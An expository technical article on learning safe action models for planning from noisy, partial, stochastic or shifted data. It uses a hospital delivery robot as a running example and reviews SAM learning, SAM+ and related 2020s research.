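- In building B, the robot needs a lit lamp, because an unlit doorway stops it automatically. It can push through shut leaves, and the leaf happens to be open during 95% of its moves. The door sensor is perfect, but the camera misreads a lit lamp as unlit 5% of the time.

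In both buildings, the log shows an open door in 95% of moves and a lit lamp in 95%, with the exceptions independent of each other. A learner cannot distinguish the buildings, however much data it has. It is unsafe in building A if it drops open(x,y) and in building B if it drops lit(x,y).

*List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) explains that Goldman and Sloane's proof has this structure, with two situations that have different true rules but identical noisy data. If the unknown error rates exceed 2ε, no algorithm can guarantee a rule that is wrong in less than a fraction ε of cases. The factor of 2 arises because, whenever the two facts disagree, any prediction is wrong in one of the two situations, so a single rule's errors are divided between them. If the facts disagree 5% of the time, and successes and failures are equally common, every rule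 is wrong at least 2.5% of the time in one of the two buildings.

Juba and colleagues conclude that learning a safe model "seems to be information-theoretically impossible" if the environment is stochastic and the fluents have different, unknown error rates. The example depends on both conditions, since the lamp in building A and the leaf in building B have to vary by chance.

Read literally, this conclusion is too strong, because a model that forbids every action is always safe. Even in the lamp example, a learner could require both an open leaf and a lit lamp, which would be safe in both buildings but would rule out some moves that work. Goldman and Sloane's theorem concerns accurate rules, whereas a sound model can still forbid actions that would work.

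This escape fails if the error rates have no known limit. *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) gives an extreme example, in which the target is either a fact or its negation and the error rate may be 0 or 1. A robot that needs the leaf open and has a perfect sensor produces the same log as one that needs it shut and has a sensor that is always wrong. To be safe in both cases, the learner has to require the leaf to be both open and shut, so it never allows the move.

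Engineers need an upper limit on the sensors' error rates, but not each sensor's exact rate. If tests show that no sensor is wrong more than 10% of the time, the learner can keep as a precondition every literal that is missing from at most about 10% of the recorded states. With enough data, the preconditions it keeps will very probably include all the real ones.

Cheraghchi, Juba and colleagues instead have the learner output a list of candidate rules, at least one of which is accurate. They prove that a short list is enough for conjunctions with few conditions if the facts are sufficiently independent. Without that assumption, the list may have to grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

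A planner could accept only plans that work under every rule on the list, much as Aineto and Scala's pessimistic learner considers every consistent model. But the hospital's fluents are far from independent, since a robot in the pharmacy is never in the ward. Even the accurate rule on the list may be wrong in a small fraction of cases, so the plans could still fail.

### Readings that are missing instead of wrong

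A missing reading does less damage than a wrong one. Juba and colleagues expected that safe learning would extend to "sufficiently benign" partial information, and Le, Juba and Stern took up the problem of partly observed states in 2024. The three-step proof shows how a guarantee can survive the gaps. The learner needs two stricter rules:

- Delete a literal from the preconditions only if the log shows that it was false before the action and also shows its value afterwards.
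- Add a literal to the effects only if the log shows that it was false before the action and true afterwards.

The first two steps of the proof still hold. For the third, suppose the learner misses a real effect. If it had deleted that literal from the preconditions, the log would have shown the literal as false before the action and true afterwards, and the learner would have added the effect. So the literal is still a precondition, and the model predicts the right next state. This argument holds for any pattern of missing readings, as long as the recorded ones are correct.

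Completeness depends on the pattern of missing readings. Suppose a needless precondition is false in a fraction r of the action's uses, and the log then has both readings with probability η. The precondition remains after N uses with probability (1 − rη)^N. If r is 10% and η is 50%, it remains after 100 uses less than 1% of the time. If η is 0, it always remains. For example, an open leaf might swing out of the camera's view, so that the camera sees the opposite leaf only when that leaf is shut. The learner would never drop "not open(y,x)" from the preconditions of move, and the robot would keep taking a longer route than necessary.

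This makes experiments with random gaps a poor guide to real sensors. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) similarly criticizes much of the research on learning from partial observations because the researchers hide facts at random in each state.

A more elaborate learner can infer some hidden values from neighboring steps. The algorithm in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* computes every combination of action rules and hidden states that fits the partial observations. A plan that works under all of them is sound if the observations are correct.

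Software can easily turn a missing reading into an error. Planning files usually list only the facts that are true, and planners treat every unlisted fact as false. If the door sensor returns nothing and the logging program leaves open(pharmacy, ward) off the list, the log records an open door as shut. A safe learner for partial observations needs a separate value for "unknown".

### Misreading the building on the day

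Even with the real action model, a plan can fail if the planner is given the wrong starting state. For example, if the sensor reports the shut door between the pharmacy and the ward as open, the planner returns pick, move and drop, and the robot drives into the door. The plan is valid from the reported state, but not from the actual one.

With thirteen fluents and a 1% error rate, about 12% of starting states contain at least one wrong reading. Many of these errors are harmless. For example, misreading a corridor door does not affect a robot that drives directly to the ward.

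An error in reading the state can also hide a violation of a safety rule. Suppose the hospital forbids any plan in which the door from the pharmacy to the ward is open. A nurse has left it open, but the sensor reports it as shut. The planner sends the robot through the corridor and calculates that the plan obeys the rule at every step, although the door stays open throughout.

One remedy is conformant planning, which looks for a plan that works from every state the robot might be starting in. In the real model, open-door requires only that the robot is in the room, so the robot could run it before every move, whether or not the door looks open. But the learned open-door still has the needless precondition that the door is not already open, so the learned model forbids this plan. Extra preconditions protect the robot when the log has gaps, but this one prevents it from guarding against an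 unreliable sensor.

The robot could also read the door again before it drives. Two independent readings, each with a 1% error rate, are both wrong only once in 10,000 times. A second reading does not help if the sensor has a lasting fault, because both readings will be wrong.

### A sensor that is wrong every time

Suppose every door sensor is wired backwards, so that open doors read as shut and shut doors as open. In the learned model, move then requires "not open(x,y)" and open-door makes "not open(x,y)" true. The robot uses the same sensors when it plans, so every plan still runs. The learned model is safe with respect to a real action model whose literals describe sensor readings instead of doors.

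The fault appears only when a person uses the vocabulary. A nurse asks for the medicine to be in the ward and the pharmacy door to be shut, and the vocabulary expresses the shut door as "not open(pharmacy, ward)". The ordinary delivery plan opens the door and leaves it open, but it satisfies this goal according to every sensor.

Execution can fail when faulty labels merge situations that the robot needs to tell apart. Suppose an image classifier labels glass doors as open whether they are open or shut. The door was open in every recorded move through a glass doorway, so the learned move action correctly requires open(x,y). When the robot meets a shut glass door, it labels the door as open and drives into it. No true action model exists over these labels, because the robot can sometimes pass and sometimes cannot in the same labeled state. A missing fluent causes the same problem, but here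 the vocabulary includes the right fluent and the classifier gives it the wrong value.

### Learning from noisy readings in practice

Several systems from 2026 tolerate noise, but none comes with a proof that its plans are sound.

OHCAM, Jewett and colleagues' system that learns by trying actions, never eliminates a candidate rule. It multiplies a rule's probability by a number between 0 and 1 for each wrong prediction the rule makes and each extra condition it contains. The system returns the most probable rules.

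In simulation, OHCAM's performance declined gradually as noise rose from zero to 40%, while the other learners' performance dropped sharply. On a robot arm with about 5% noise in perception and execution, OHCAM solved all 15 test tasks after 250 recorded actions. Conditional-SAM, the safe learner for conditional effects, failed, and its model allowed no plan for any task in one of the two sets.

OHCAM favors rules with few conditions, which helps it handle noise but separates it from safe learning, because a conservative learner keeps as many conditions as the data allow. Jewett and colleagues prove that the search finds the most probable rule, but that rule can still let a robot drive into a door.

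Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, measured soundness directly. Their neural network, DIAS, learns actions from the states before and after each step and the action's name, but not the objects it involved. They called a learned model sound if it never predicted an impossible next state for 500 test states from each of three larger problems. This criterion is weaker than the definition of a safe model.

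Like SAM learning, DIAS training favors as many preconditions as the data allow. Without this preference, 64 of 70 models trained on clean data were complete, but only 12 were sound. With it, 56 were both complete and sound.

They then flipped the recorded values of randomly chosen facts in the training data. The table totals their results over fourteen planning domains, with five runs in each. They could not score every run at the higher noise levels.

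| Average wrong facts per recorded step | Sound runs (of 70) | Sound and complete runs (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 |
| 2 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 25 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |

The effect of noise varied by domain. In three domains, every run stayed sound at up to four wrong facts per step, and the only failures were incomplete models. In a logistics domain, one wrong fact per step made all five models unsound, though all five were complete. Reiter and colleagues think training probably dropped real preconditions because noise made them appear violated in a few percent of steps. More training data rarely helped. They also note that random flips only approximate real perception errors.

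### Learning from images

Other systems have to work out the states from pictures. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) train neural networks jointly to label the facts in each image, guess which action happened between images and learn the action model. The system receives the vocabulary, the names and parameters of the actions, and the exact first and last states of each trace. Each image has to show enough to determine the whole state.

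When the actions aren't recorded, the networks can learn labels, actions and a model that agree with each other but are all wrong, just as the log and the model agreed after the door sensor's glitch. In a world of toy blocks, for example, the networks might confuse picking a block up from the table with lifting it off another block, because the two look much alike.

To prevent this, the researchers interrupt training at regular intervals and take three or four traces. A conventional optimization program finds the states, actions and model that come closest to the networks' guesses while obeying the rules of planning exactly. The networks then train on this corrected version.

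The system recovered the true action model in all six test settings from simple pictures of standard planning puzzles. Logical consistency alone can't guarantee this, because a consistent answer can be false. The known first and last states connect the labels to real facts.

*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet et al., 2026) drops the requirement that every image show the whole state. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper is outside the camera's view, so the image does not show whether the gripper is holding a block. The paper's system, NeSyAM, keeps a probability for each hidden fact and refines it using the actions, the other images and a full description of the final state.

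When the images showed everything, NeSyAM found all the relevant preconditions and effects. ROSAME-I, an older system, scored higher on the full list of candidates, including those irrelevant to an action. When parts of the images were hidden, NeSyAM found the relevant facts more consistently, but results on the full list were mixed. NeSyAM also assumes that an action never adds a fact that is already true. A hospital robot that runs open-door on an open door would break this assumption.

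Even with a perfect action model learned from images, a plan can fail if the starting state is misread. In one of Xi and colleagues' settings, the network labeled 97.8% of individual facts correctly, and each state had 36 facts. If the errors were independent, fewer than half of the states would be entirely correct. Xi and colleagues gave the system exact starting states for its training traces, but a robot that had to read its own starting state with this network would often plan from a state that contains an error.

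## Actions whose outcome varies

Suppose the hospital's sensors read everything correctly, but the robot's gripper sometimes slips and pick(box, pharmacy) leaves the box where it was. The same action from the same state then has two possible outcomes. Something nobody logs, such as grease on the cardboard, may cause the slip, but the outcome still looks random to a learner without that information.

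SAM learning infers from a single recorded pickup that pickups always work, which is valid if actions are deterministic. If the gripper sometimes slips, the first step of the plan can fail, and the robot then drives to the ward carrying nothing.

Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, work out which of the three inference rules still hold when an action's outcome is random. The not-a-precondition rule still holds. The must-be-an-effect rule holds in a weaker form, which says that the action can cause the change but may not do so every time. The not-an-effect rule fails, because a literal that is missing after one run may be an effect that happened not to occur.

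Step 3 of the soundness proof depends on that last rule, so the proof fails for effects that happen only sometimes. Juba and Stern conclude that strict safety is unattainable here and accept probabilistic safety instead.

### A log without failures

The traces may not show whether the gripper slips. Stern and Juba define a trace as a record of "a successful execution", and in their analysis of how much data a learner needs, every sampled trace ends in a state that satisfies its goal. An operator who follows this definition discards the runs in which a slip ruined the delivery.

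Suppose the gripper works with probability p and the operator keeps only the runs in which it worked. A gripper that slips half the time then leaves the same log as one that never slips, so no statistical method can recover p from these runs, however many there are.

A slip can still get into the log if the robot tries again and the delivery succeeds. SAM learning ignores it, because a pickup that changes nothing adds no effect to the learned model, and the successful retry adds holding(p). Slips that end a run never enter the log, and those are likely to be the worst ones.

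Some newer learners do learn from failed actions. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, a learner for domains with numerical quantities. It uses successful and failed observations to refine a cautious model and a more optimistic one. But it collects those observations by exploring, so it is unsuitable for a nano-robot that must never fail an action.

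### A hundred clean tries

Now suppose the operator keeps everything and the log shows 100 pickups without a slip. If the slip rate is q and the tries are independent, the probability of seeing no slips is (1 − q)^100. This probability is 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the slip rate is about 3%.

A plan with thirty pickups works with probability (1 − q)^30, if slips are independent and any one of them ruins the plan. At the upper bound on q, this is 0.05^(30/100), or about 41%. The true slip rate may be far lower, even zero, but after 100 clean tries it is still possible that the plan fails more often than it works. If pickups were deterministic, the first try would have shown whether they slip. Raising the plan's worst-case chance of success to 95% takes about 1,750 clean pickups.

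The calculation assumes independence twice, and the two assumptions cause opposite errors when they fail. If the operator recorded all 100 pickups in one afternoon with new gripper pads, they count as fewer than 100 independent tries, and the 3% is too low. But if most slips happen on days when the pads are worn, more plans run without a slip, and at the same average slip rate the robot succeeds more than 41% of the time.

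The figure also assumes that all thirty steps share one failure rate. Suppose the plan uses thirty different actions once each, and the log has 100 independent tries of each action, all successful. Those tries amount to 100 successful runs of the whole plan, so the 95% upper bound on the plan's failure rate is 3%. Multiplying thirty separate lower bounds on the actions' success rates again gives the plan a 41% success rate, which is much too pessimistic.

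### Intervals in place of certainties

Juba and Stern's algorithm, SAM+, handles preconditions exactly as SAM learning does, so any action the learned model allows can be executed. This part of the guarantee does not involve probabilities. For effects, SAM+ learns probability intervals instead of treating each effect as always or never occurring.

For each action and literal, the algorithm uses only runs in which the literal was false beforehand, since a run in which it was already true gives no evidence about whether the action makes it true. Let n be the number of these runs and k the number in which the literal became true. Let δ be the accepted chance that an interval does not contain the true probability.

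| Record in the log | Interval for the true probability | Example with n = 100, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never became true | 0 to ln(1/δ)/n | 0 to 3% |
| Became true every time | 1 − ln(1/δ)/n to 1 | 97% to 100% |
| Became true sometimes | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | 66% to 94% when k = 80 |
| No such runs (n = 0) | 0 to 1 | no information |

With no failures, the result is nearly the same 3% as in the direct calculation. A single failure moves the literal to the wider formula, so with 99 successes in 100, the lower limit drops from 97% to 85%. An exact calculation would put it at about 95%.

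A planner needs all the intervals to be right, so SAM+ divides δ by the number of literals times the number of actions. The three-room hospital has 26 literals and 18 actions, counting each doorway and room separately. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval needs a δ of about 0.01%. If an effect never occurs in 100 tries of an action, the upper limit on its probability is then 9%.

Juba and Stern call an interval model safe if every true probability lies inside its interval. A model whose intervals all run from 0 to 1 is safe but useless, like the earlier model that forbids every action. The planner looks for a policy that maximizes the worst-case chance of reaching the goal over all sets of probabilities the intervals permit. If the model is safe, the policy's real chance of reaching the goal is at least as high as this worst case.

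### Separate coin tosses

SAM+ assumes that, given the state before an action, each fluent changes independently of the others. Without some restriction like this, the model would need, for each action, a probability for every possible next state from every state. For the hospital's thirteen fluents and eighteen actions, that is about 1.2 billion probabilities, compared with 468 intervals under the assumption.

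The hospital's gripper violates the assumption that effects are independent. A pickup has two effects, holding(box) and not in(box, pharmacy), which occur together or not at all. If pickups work 80% of the time, a model with independent effects assigns a probability of only 64% to a successful pickup. It assigns 32% to states that never occur, in which the robot holds a box that is still in the pharmacy, or the box is neither held nor in the pharmacy.

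That error makes the planner too pessimistic, but the planner can also be too optimistic. Suppose each press of a dispenser drops either gloves or bandages into the robot's tray, with equal probability. With enough data, SAM+ would estimate the chance of getting both from one press at nearly 25%, when the true chance is zero. So the bound on success can fail even with plentiful, accurate data.

Deng and Juba remove this assumption. Their learner treats an action as having a small number of possible outcomes, each of which may set any number of fluents at once. For example, a pickup would have two outcomes, "gripped" and "slipped". The time and data the learner needs grow polynomially as long as the number of outcomes stays below a constant.

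### Almost as good as whoever drove the robot

How well will the robot do with a SAM+ model? Juba and Stern's theorem compares it with the policies that produced the traces. Let p be the probability that those policies solve a problem drawn from the usual mix, L the average number of steps they take, and ε the loss that the user will accept. Write |A| for the number of actions and |F| for the number of fluents. A sufficient number of independent traces is

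4096 · |A|² · |F|³ · L² · ln(4|F||A|/δ) / ((1 − ε)⁴ · ε⁴)

With at least this many traces, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that the learned model has policies that solve new problems from the same mix with probability at least p − ε.

The formula is polynomial, so doubling the number of fluents multiplies the number of traces required by only a little more than eight. But for the three-room hospital, with four-step deliveries, a loss of ten percentage points and δ at 5%, the formula requires about seven quadrillion traces. This is a worst-case figure and far fewer may be enough, but the paper reports no experiments that would show how many.

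The guarantee is relative to p. If the operators completed 70% of their deliveries, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 70% minus ε. The robot may do better, because the planner can combine actions in ways that no operator tried, but it inherits failures that come from the operators' choice of actions. Suppose they always gripped boxes from the side, which slips 20% of the time, when a grip from above would slip 1% of the time. The learned model does not allow the grip from above, because nobody recorded it.

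Because p is an average over problems as well as over chance, it can be fairly high even when some deliveries nearly always fail. The planner's worst-case success probability for a particular delivery is more useful, since it does not depend on how well the operators did. A hospital could have the robot call a porter whenever that probability falls below 90%.

Unlike the 2017 learner, SAM+ accepts recordings of failed runs. The theorem assumes that the traces are a fair sample of what happened when the policies ran, so the failures must be included. If the operator removes them from the log, then after 100 recorded pickups SAM+ will estimate a success rate of 97% to 100% for a gripper that slips half the time.

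### A box left behind and a broken vial

Juba and Stern measure a policy by how often it reaches the goal. Every failure counts the same.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a glass vial and can pick it up with a suction cup or a clamp. The suction cup works 95% of the time, and when it fails, the vial stays on the shelf. The clamp works 97% of the time, and when it fails, the vial falls and breaks. A planner that maximizes the chance of delivery chooses the clamp. Over 1,000 deliveries, the clamp would break about 30 vials, possibly of a drug that is dangerous to touch, whereas the suction cup would leave about 50 on the shelf.

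If the shelf holds spare vials and the robot may try twice, the clamp delivers 99.91% of the time and the suction cup 99.75%, so the planner still chooses the clamp and the glass still ends up on the floor.

If the vocabulary has a fluent for broken vials, the hospital can add "no vial is broken" to the goal. With two tries allowed, the clamp's success rate falls to 97% and the planner switches to the suction cup. SAM+ is better than plain SAM learning here because it allows for breakages that no trace contains. After 100 uses without a breakage, it still allows for a breakage rate of up to 3%.

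But with time for only one try, the added condition doesn't change the success rates. The clamp still succeeds 97% of the time and the suction cup 95%, because a vial left on the shelf and a broken vial both count as one missed goal. To distinguish them, someone has to assign each a penalty, which the traces don't include. If the penalty is 1 for a vial left behind and 100 for a broken one, the average penalty per delivery is 0.05 for the suction cup and 3 for the clamp.

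### A nurse shuts the door

A plan can also fail when the gripper never slips. The robot picks up the box and opens the door to the ward, but a nurse shuts the door before the robot drives through. The learned model described every action correctly. The induction from single actions to whole plans fails because it assumes that the state after one step is the state before the next.

Planning researchers call such a change an exogenous event, and classical planning rules it out by definition. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides, lists the assumptions of classical planning as a finite and static world, a single actor, no concurrent actions, determinism, no exogenous events and full observability. According to the slides, most real environments do not satisfy these assumptions.

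The soundness theorem cannot distinguish plans by how exposed they are to outside interference. For example, the robot could pick up the box before or after opening the door. Both plans have four steps and are sound, but in the second the door is open during the pickup, so a passing nurse has more time to shut it.

The definition of a safe model applies to each state separately, so if the robot observes the building again before each action and the learned preconditions hold, it can execute that action. A robot that checks this way stops at the shut door and plans again from there. But it is no longer guaranteed to reach the goal, because there may be no plan left if the nurse has meanwhile taken the box away.

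Another approach is to include the effects of other people's actions in the probabilities of an action's outcomes. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses the term "implicit-event models" for action models that do this with outside events in general. It contrasts them with models that give each event its own probability of occurring, and warns that actions and events can interact in complicated ways. *Planning with External Events* (2013) models events separately. Its planner builds a network of linked probabilities from a plan and uses it to estimate the plan's chance of success.

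Folding the nurses' door-shutting into the robot's actions would suit SAM+ if nurses shut doors at a steady rate. If a nurse shuts an open door during 2% of recorded pickups, the log looks the same as if picking up a box occasionally shut doors. A planner using this model would rightly prefer to open the door last. This fails if nurses shut doors mainly at night, or mainly when they see the robot coming with a box. Juba and Stern formally assume that only the agent changes the world, and they leave open the question of how to learn outside effects.

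### Several robots under one planner

*Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) extends safe learning to teams whose members act at the same time, which adds the difficulty of working out whose action caused which effect. If one robot presses a button by a door while another holds up a key card, and the door opens, the learner can infer only that at least one of the two actions opens doors.

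Their algorithm, MA-SAM, stores this as the clause "the button opens the door or the card does". If another recording shows a robot holding up the card alone and the door staying shut, the learner removes the card from the clause, so the button must be the cause. If the ambiguity remains, the learner removes both actions from the model, unless their preconditions still include the door being open. A second version, MA-SAM+, keeps the pair as a joint action, "press and hold up the card together", whose effect the recordings establish. In one warehouse-style domain with ten recorded steps, MA-SAM's model solved none of the test problems and MA-SAM+'s solved 73%.

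Both versions provably produce safe models, but more data can make MA-SAM's model worse. In a block-stacking domain, MA-SAM allowed the stacking action after 45 recorded steps. After five more steps, it removed an unneeded precondition but could no longer determine which of two simultaneous actions had caused a change. It then dropped stacking and could not solve any test problems. The number of traces a safe learner needs can also grow exponentially with the number of agents, and no algorithm solved any problems in a test with sixteen rovers.

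The guarantee covers a team that one planner directs. It assumes that the log is complete and records which team member performed each action, that outcomes are deterministic, and that simultaneous actions do not interfere with one another. Mordoch and colleagues also consider dropping the last assumption. If any combination of actions might conflict, only the combinations already in the log are safe to use. If conflicts never involve more than two actions at once, a group of three is safe when the log contains every pair within it. Joint effects, such as two robots lifting a bed that neither could lift alone, cannot be inferred from recordings of each robot alone.

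A nurse is not a member of such a team. Even if the log names the nurse and the learner builds a perfect model of how nurses shut doors, that model gives only the conditions and results of shutting a door, not when a nurse will do it. The planner chooses the robots' actions but can at best predict the nurse's.

The planner could instead look for a plan that works whatever the nurse does. A conservative model of the nurse is unsuitable for this because it rules out actions the nurse can take. If every recorded nurse shut doors only while the robot was elsewhere, and the learner counts the robot's position among the candidate preconditions, then under the learned model no nurse can shut a door in front of the robot. To guard against other people's actions, a planner needs the optimistic end of Aineto and Scala's range for those people and the pessimistic end for its own robot.

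## When use differs from the recorded traces

A slipping gripper violates one of the assumptions behind the soundness proof, but a change in the robot's errands does not. If the assumptions hold, a plan for a completely new errand is as sound as a plan for the daily medicine round.

If the robot's errands change and nothing else is wrong, the planner fails to find a plan more often, but the plans it does return still work. Safe learning also has a guarantee about how often the planner finds a plan, but like most guarantees in machine learning, it covers only new cases that resemble the training cases.

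### How many traces are enough

Juba and colleagues prove that SAM learning is approximately complete. They assume that planning problems come at random from some distribution of solvable problems, and that each trace records a plan for a problem drawn from it. The user picks ε, the acceptable share of new problems that the planner will miss, and δ, the acceptable risk that the recordings happen to be unrepresentative. A sufficient number of traces is

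(1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · B + ln(1/δ))

where B counts the ways to fill a fluent's parameters from an action's parameters, added up over every pair of a fluent and an action. With that many traces, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model leaves at most a share ε of new problems unsolved.

The paper's example of a truck delivering packages has two kinds of fluent, at(truck, location) and on(package, truck), and three actions: move, load and unload. Move involves two locations, so "at" fits it in two ways. "At" and "on" each fit load in one way and unload in one way, so B is 6. For 5% error and 5% risk, the formula gives 324 traces. The paper's list of actions also uses a fluent for a package's location, which the calculation omits. Including it raises B to 8 and the number of traces to 412. For the hospital robot, B is 20 and the formula gives 939 traces, no matter how many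 rooms or packages the hospital has.

The proof relies on adequacy. An action model is ε-adequate if a new trace from the same source has at most an ε chance of containing a step that the model forbids. If a model of the truck is not 5%-adequate, each trace has more than a 5% chance of ruling it out, so the chance that it is consistent with all 324 traces is below 0.95^324, or about six in a hundred million. There are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models, because each of twelve entries (six for preconditions and six for effects) can be a fluent, its negation or nothing. The chance that the learner ends up with a model that is not 5%-adequate is therefore at most about 3%.

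An adequate model usually allows the plan the demonstrator would have used for a new problem. Because the model is also safe, it correctly predicts each state along that plan, so the planner can find at least that one. The 324 figure is a worst case. When Juba and colleagues tested SAM learning on twelve domains from planning competitions, one or two traces were always enough to recover the real action model.

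Stern and Juba point out that the demonstrators may fail to solve some solvable problems, in which case the bound covers only the problems they could solve. They also explain how to interpret a refusal. Suppose 90% of the tasks people set are possible, and the planner refuses 5% of those. Counting the impossible tasks, it refuses 14.5% of all tasks, and 31% of the refused tasks were possible. Cutting that 31% to 5% would take more than eight times as many traces.

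All of this assumes that new tasks come from the same mix as the recorded ones. If no kind of task becomes more than three times as common, the share of missed tasks can at most triple, from 5% to 15%. The theorem gives no limit for tasks that could never have appeared in the recordings. Suppose the vocabulary has a fluent for night, and the operators recorded every trace by day. "Not night" held before every recorded action, so the learner keeps it as a precondition of all four actions. The planner then solves no tasks at night, even if it solves 95% of daytime tasks.

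Research on classifiers that may decline to answer has found a similar trade-off. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) presents an algorithm that makes few errors on new examples from any source and seldom declines examples from the training source. How often it declines examples from a new source depends on how far that source is from the training source. The algorithm needs unlabeled examples from the new source. SAM learning does not need them because preconditions are conjunctions, so it can keep every condition that the traces have not ruled out.

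### When "no plan" is the wrong answer

A patient on the ward needs a drug from the pharmacy at three in the morning, but the planner finds no plan. The robot could have made the trip, since darkness doesn't affect it, but failing to find a plan doesn't violate any guarantee.

How much this matters depends on whether someone else can go. If a porter is on duty, the refusal delays the errand by a few minutes. If the hospital bought the robot so it could do without a night porter, the patient waits until somebody is free.

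Stern and Juba's nano-robots have the same problem. One reason for never letting them fail was that a failed delivery leaves the patient uncured, but a refusal does too. Refusing is better only because the doctors find out before treatment starts and can choose another treatment, if there is one.

A warning also does little good unless the system acts on it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes a planner that labels each step as certified, infeasible or not converged. Between a fifth and a quarter of test episodes still ended in a safety violation. Most of these violations followed a plan that the system had flagged as unsafe, because it had no fallback for such steps.

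*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes theories of abstention that assign a loss to refusing. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of α, refusing makes sense only when the chance of error is above α. For example, if a late drug does a tenth as much harm as a robot stuck in a doorway, the robot should go unless it is more than 10% likely to get stuck. A conservative learner instead treats a failed plan as infinitely worse than no plan.

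A nurse would probably steer the robot to the pharmacy by hand. That would add a night-time trace, and the learner would then remove "not night" from the preconditions of every action the nurse used, which does no harm here.

### A condition that never varied during recording

When a condition that changes is missing from the model's vocabulary, the planner can't detect the change, so it may return a plan that fails instead of refusing. Suppose the vocabulary has no term for wet floors, one delivery in a hundred meets one, and the robot skids on them. The probability that a hospital's log of 100 deliveries includes no wet floor is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the robot then makes 50 deliveries a day, it will skid about every other day.

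That calculation assumes that floors are as wet in use as they were during recording. If the operators recorded in June and people track in snow in January, the rate might rise from 1% to 20%. The chance of at least one skid in ten deliveries would then be 89%. If the model had a fluent for dry floors, the wet floors would lead to refusals instead of skids.

Product developers have met this problem too. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the fault that led a robot vacuum cleaner to catch a sleeping woman's hair became apparent only after the product went on sale in Asia. They use it as an example of a design decision that looks harmless in early testing but matters once a system is in wide use.

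### New objects of a known type

The pharmacy starts sending out glass vials. Somebody registers each vial as a package, since the planner has no other type for things the robot carries. Every package in the recorded traces was a cardboard box.

The learned model of drop(p,x) applies to any package. The robot's gripper releases packages a few centimeters above the floor, which never damaged a box but shatters a glass vial. The plan still reaches its goal because the literal in(vial, ward) is true. If the gripper cannot hold smooth glass at all, the vial never leaves the pharmacy and the plan fails.

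Lifted learning makes this possible because it assumes that an object's type captures everything about it that matters to the action. Stern and Juba's unlifted learner would not have allowed the vial to be handled, because it has no recording of that particular object. This restriction makes it nearly useless for boxes, but it gives the right answer for the first vial.

Adding a fluent fragile(p) would restore the refusal. No recorded package was fragile, so the learner would keep "not fragile(p)" as a precondition of pick and drop until an operator showed the robot handling glass. But someone has to set the fluent for each new vial, and if they forget, the vial usually counts as not fragile.

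*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) deals with robots in this situation, where a skill that normally works fails on a particular object. The robot learns a new behavior to get past the obstacle and then plans again from there. The robot has to fail first, and the method helps only if the robot can notice and undo the failure.

### A building that has changed

From trace 2, the learner inferred that the robot can drive through a doorway while both leaves are open. Then a contractor refits the doors, and they now jam when both leaves are open, so "not open(y,x)" has become a real precondition of move. The learned model no longer contains this condition, even though the vocabulary can express it, the sensors are accurate and the doors behave the same way every time.

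New recordings will not restore it, because SAM learning never puts a deleted precondition back. As with the spring closer on the fire door, the hospital has to discard its old traces. A learner that sees only new traces would start with "not open(y,x)" as a precondition and keep it, since operators who know about the jam never open both leaves. The planner would then refuse many tasks again, as it did early on, and the count toward 939 traces would restart. The hospital also has to know that the doors changed and when, which is easy if there is a contractor's invoice but hard if the hinges wear out slowly.

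*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) bears on whether the robot could detect the change by itself. The learner in the paper imitates an expert and is allowed to stop when its training no longer applies, as when a self-driving car trained on dry roads meets a blizzard and should pull over. The learner gets full recordings from the old environment. From the new one, it gets recordings of the expert that show the states but not the actions, like dashcam footage without the steering data.

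Many policies may fit the old recordings. The learner follows one of them and picks a small set of others as validators. At each step it checks whether they would all do the same thing, and it stops at the first disagreement. Goel and colleagues prove that such a learner seldom stops in the old environment and, in the new one, does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The footage from the new environment is essential because, if the expert meets entirely different states there, no amount of data from the old environment can determine what the expert would do.

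The method works best when the new environment looks different, as a blizzard does. After the refit, the hospital's doors produce the same logged states as before, so the validators have no new states on which to disagree. The basic theorem also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments, but operators who know about the jam now act differently in the same logged state. Goel and colleagues extend their results to experts who change their behavior, with a guarantee that weakens as the difference grows.

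### Plans that nobody demonstrated

In both hospital recordings, the operators drove the robot from the pharmacy to the ward through the corridor. Nobody has ever driven it there directly, but the planner uses the direct route on every delivery because it takes four steps instead of six.

The learned model permits this because it treats all doorways alike and lets the planner join allowed actions in any order. This generalization is useful if the assumptions hold, because without it the robot could only replay old deliveries. But suppose the operators went the long way round because the power cables of two ventilators run across the floor behind the direct doorway. The vocabulary has no fluent for cables, and every planned delivery crosses them, though no recorded delivery did.

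The order of actions can also make a plan fail. Suppose the gripper can hold only one box, and every recorded delivery involved a single box. If the goal is to deliver three boxes, the planner has the robot pick up all three and drive once, which takes eight steps instead of thirteen. The learner cannot represent the limit because the other boxes are not parameters of pick(p,x).

The planner itself creates a distribution shift, even if the hospital and its errands stay the same. Researchers often see this when they plan with world models, which are neural networks that predict the next state. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that nothing keeps the planner's candidate action sequences close to the training data, so the search reaches states that the network rarely or never saw. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026),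 a robot arm had to move a cube, and the network predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. The planner exploited these errors, which better search could not have fixed.

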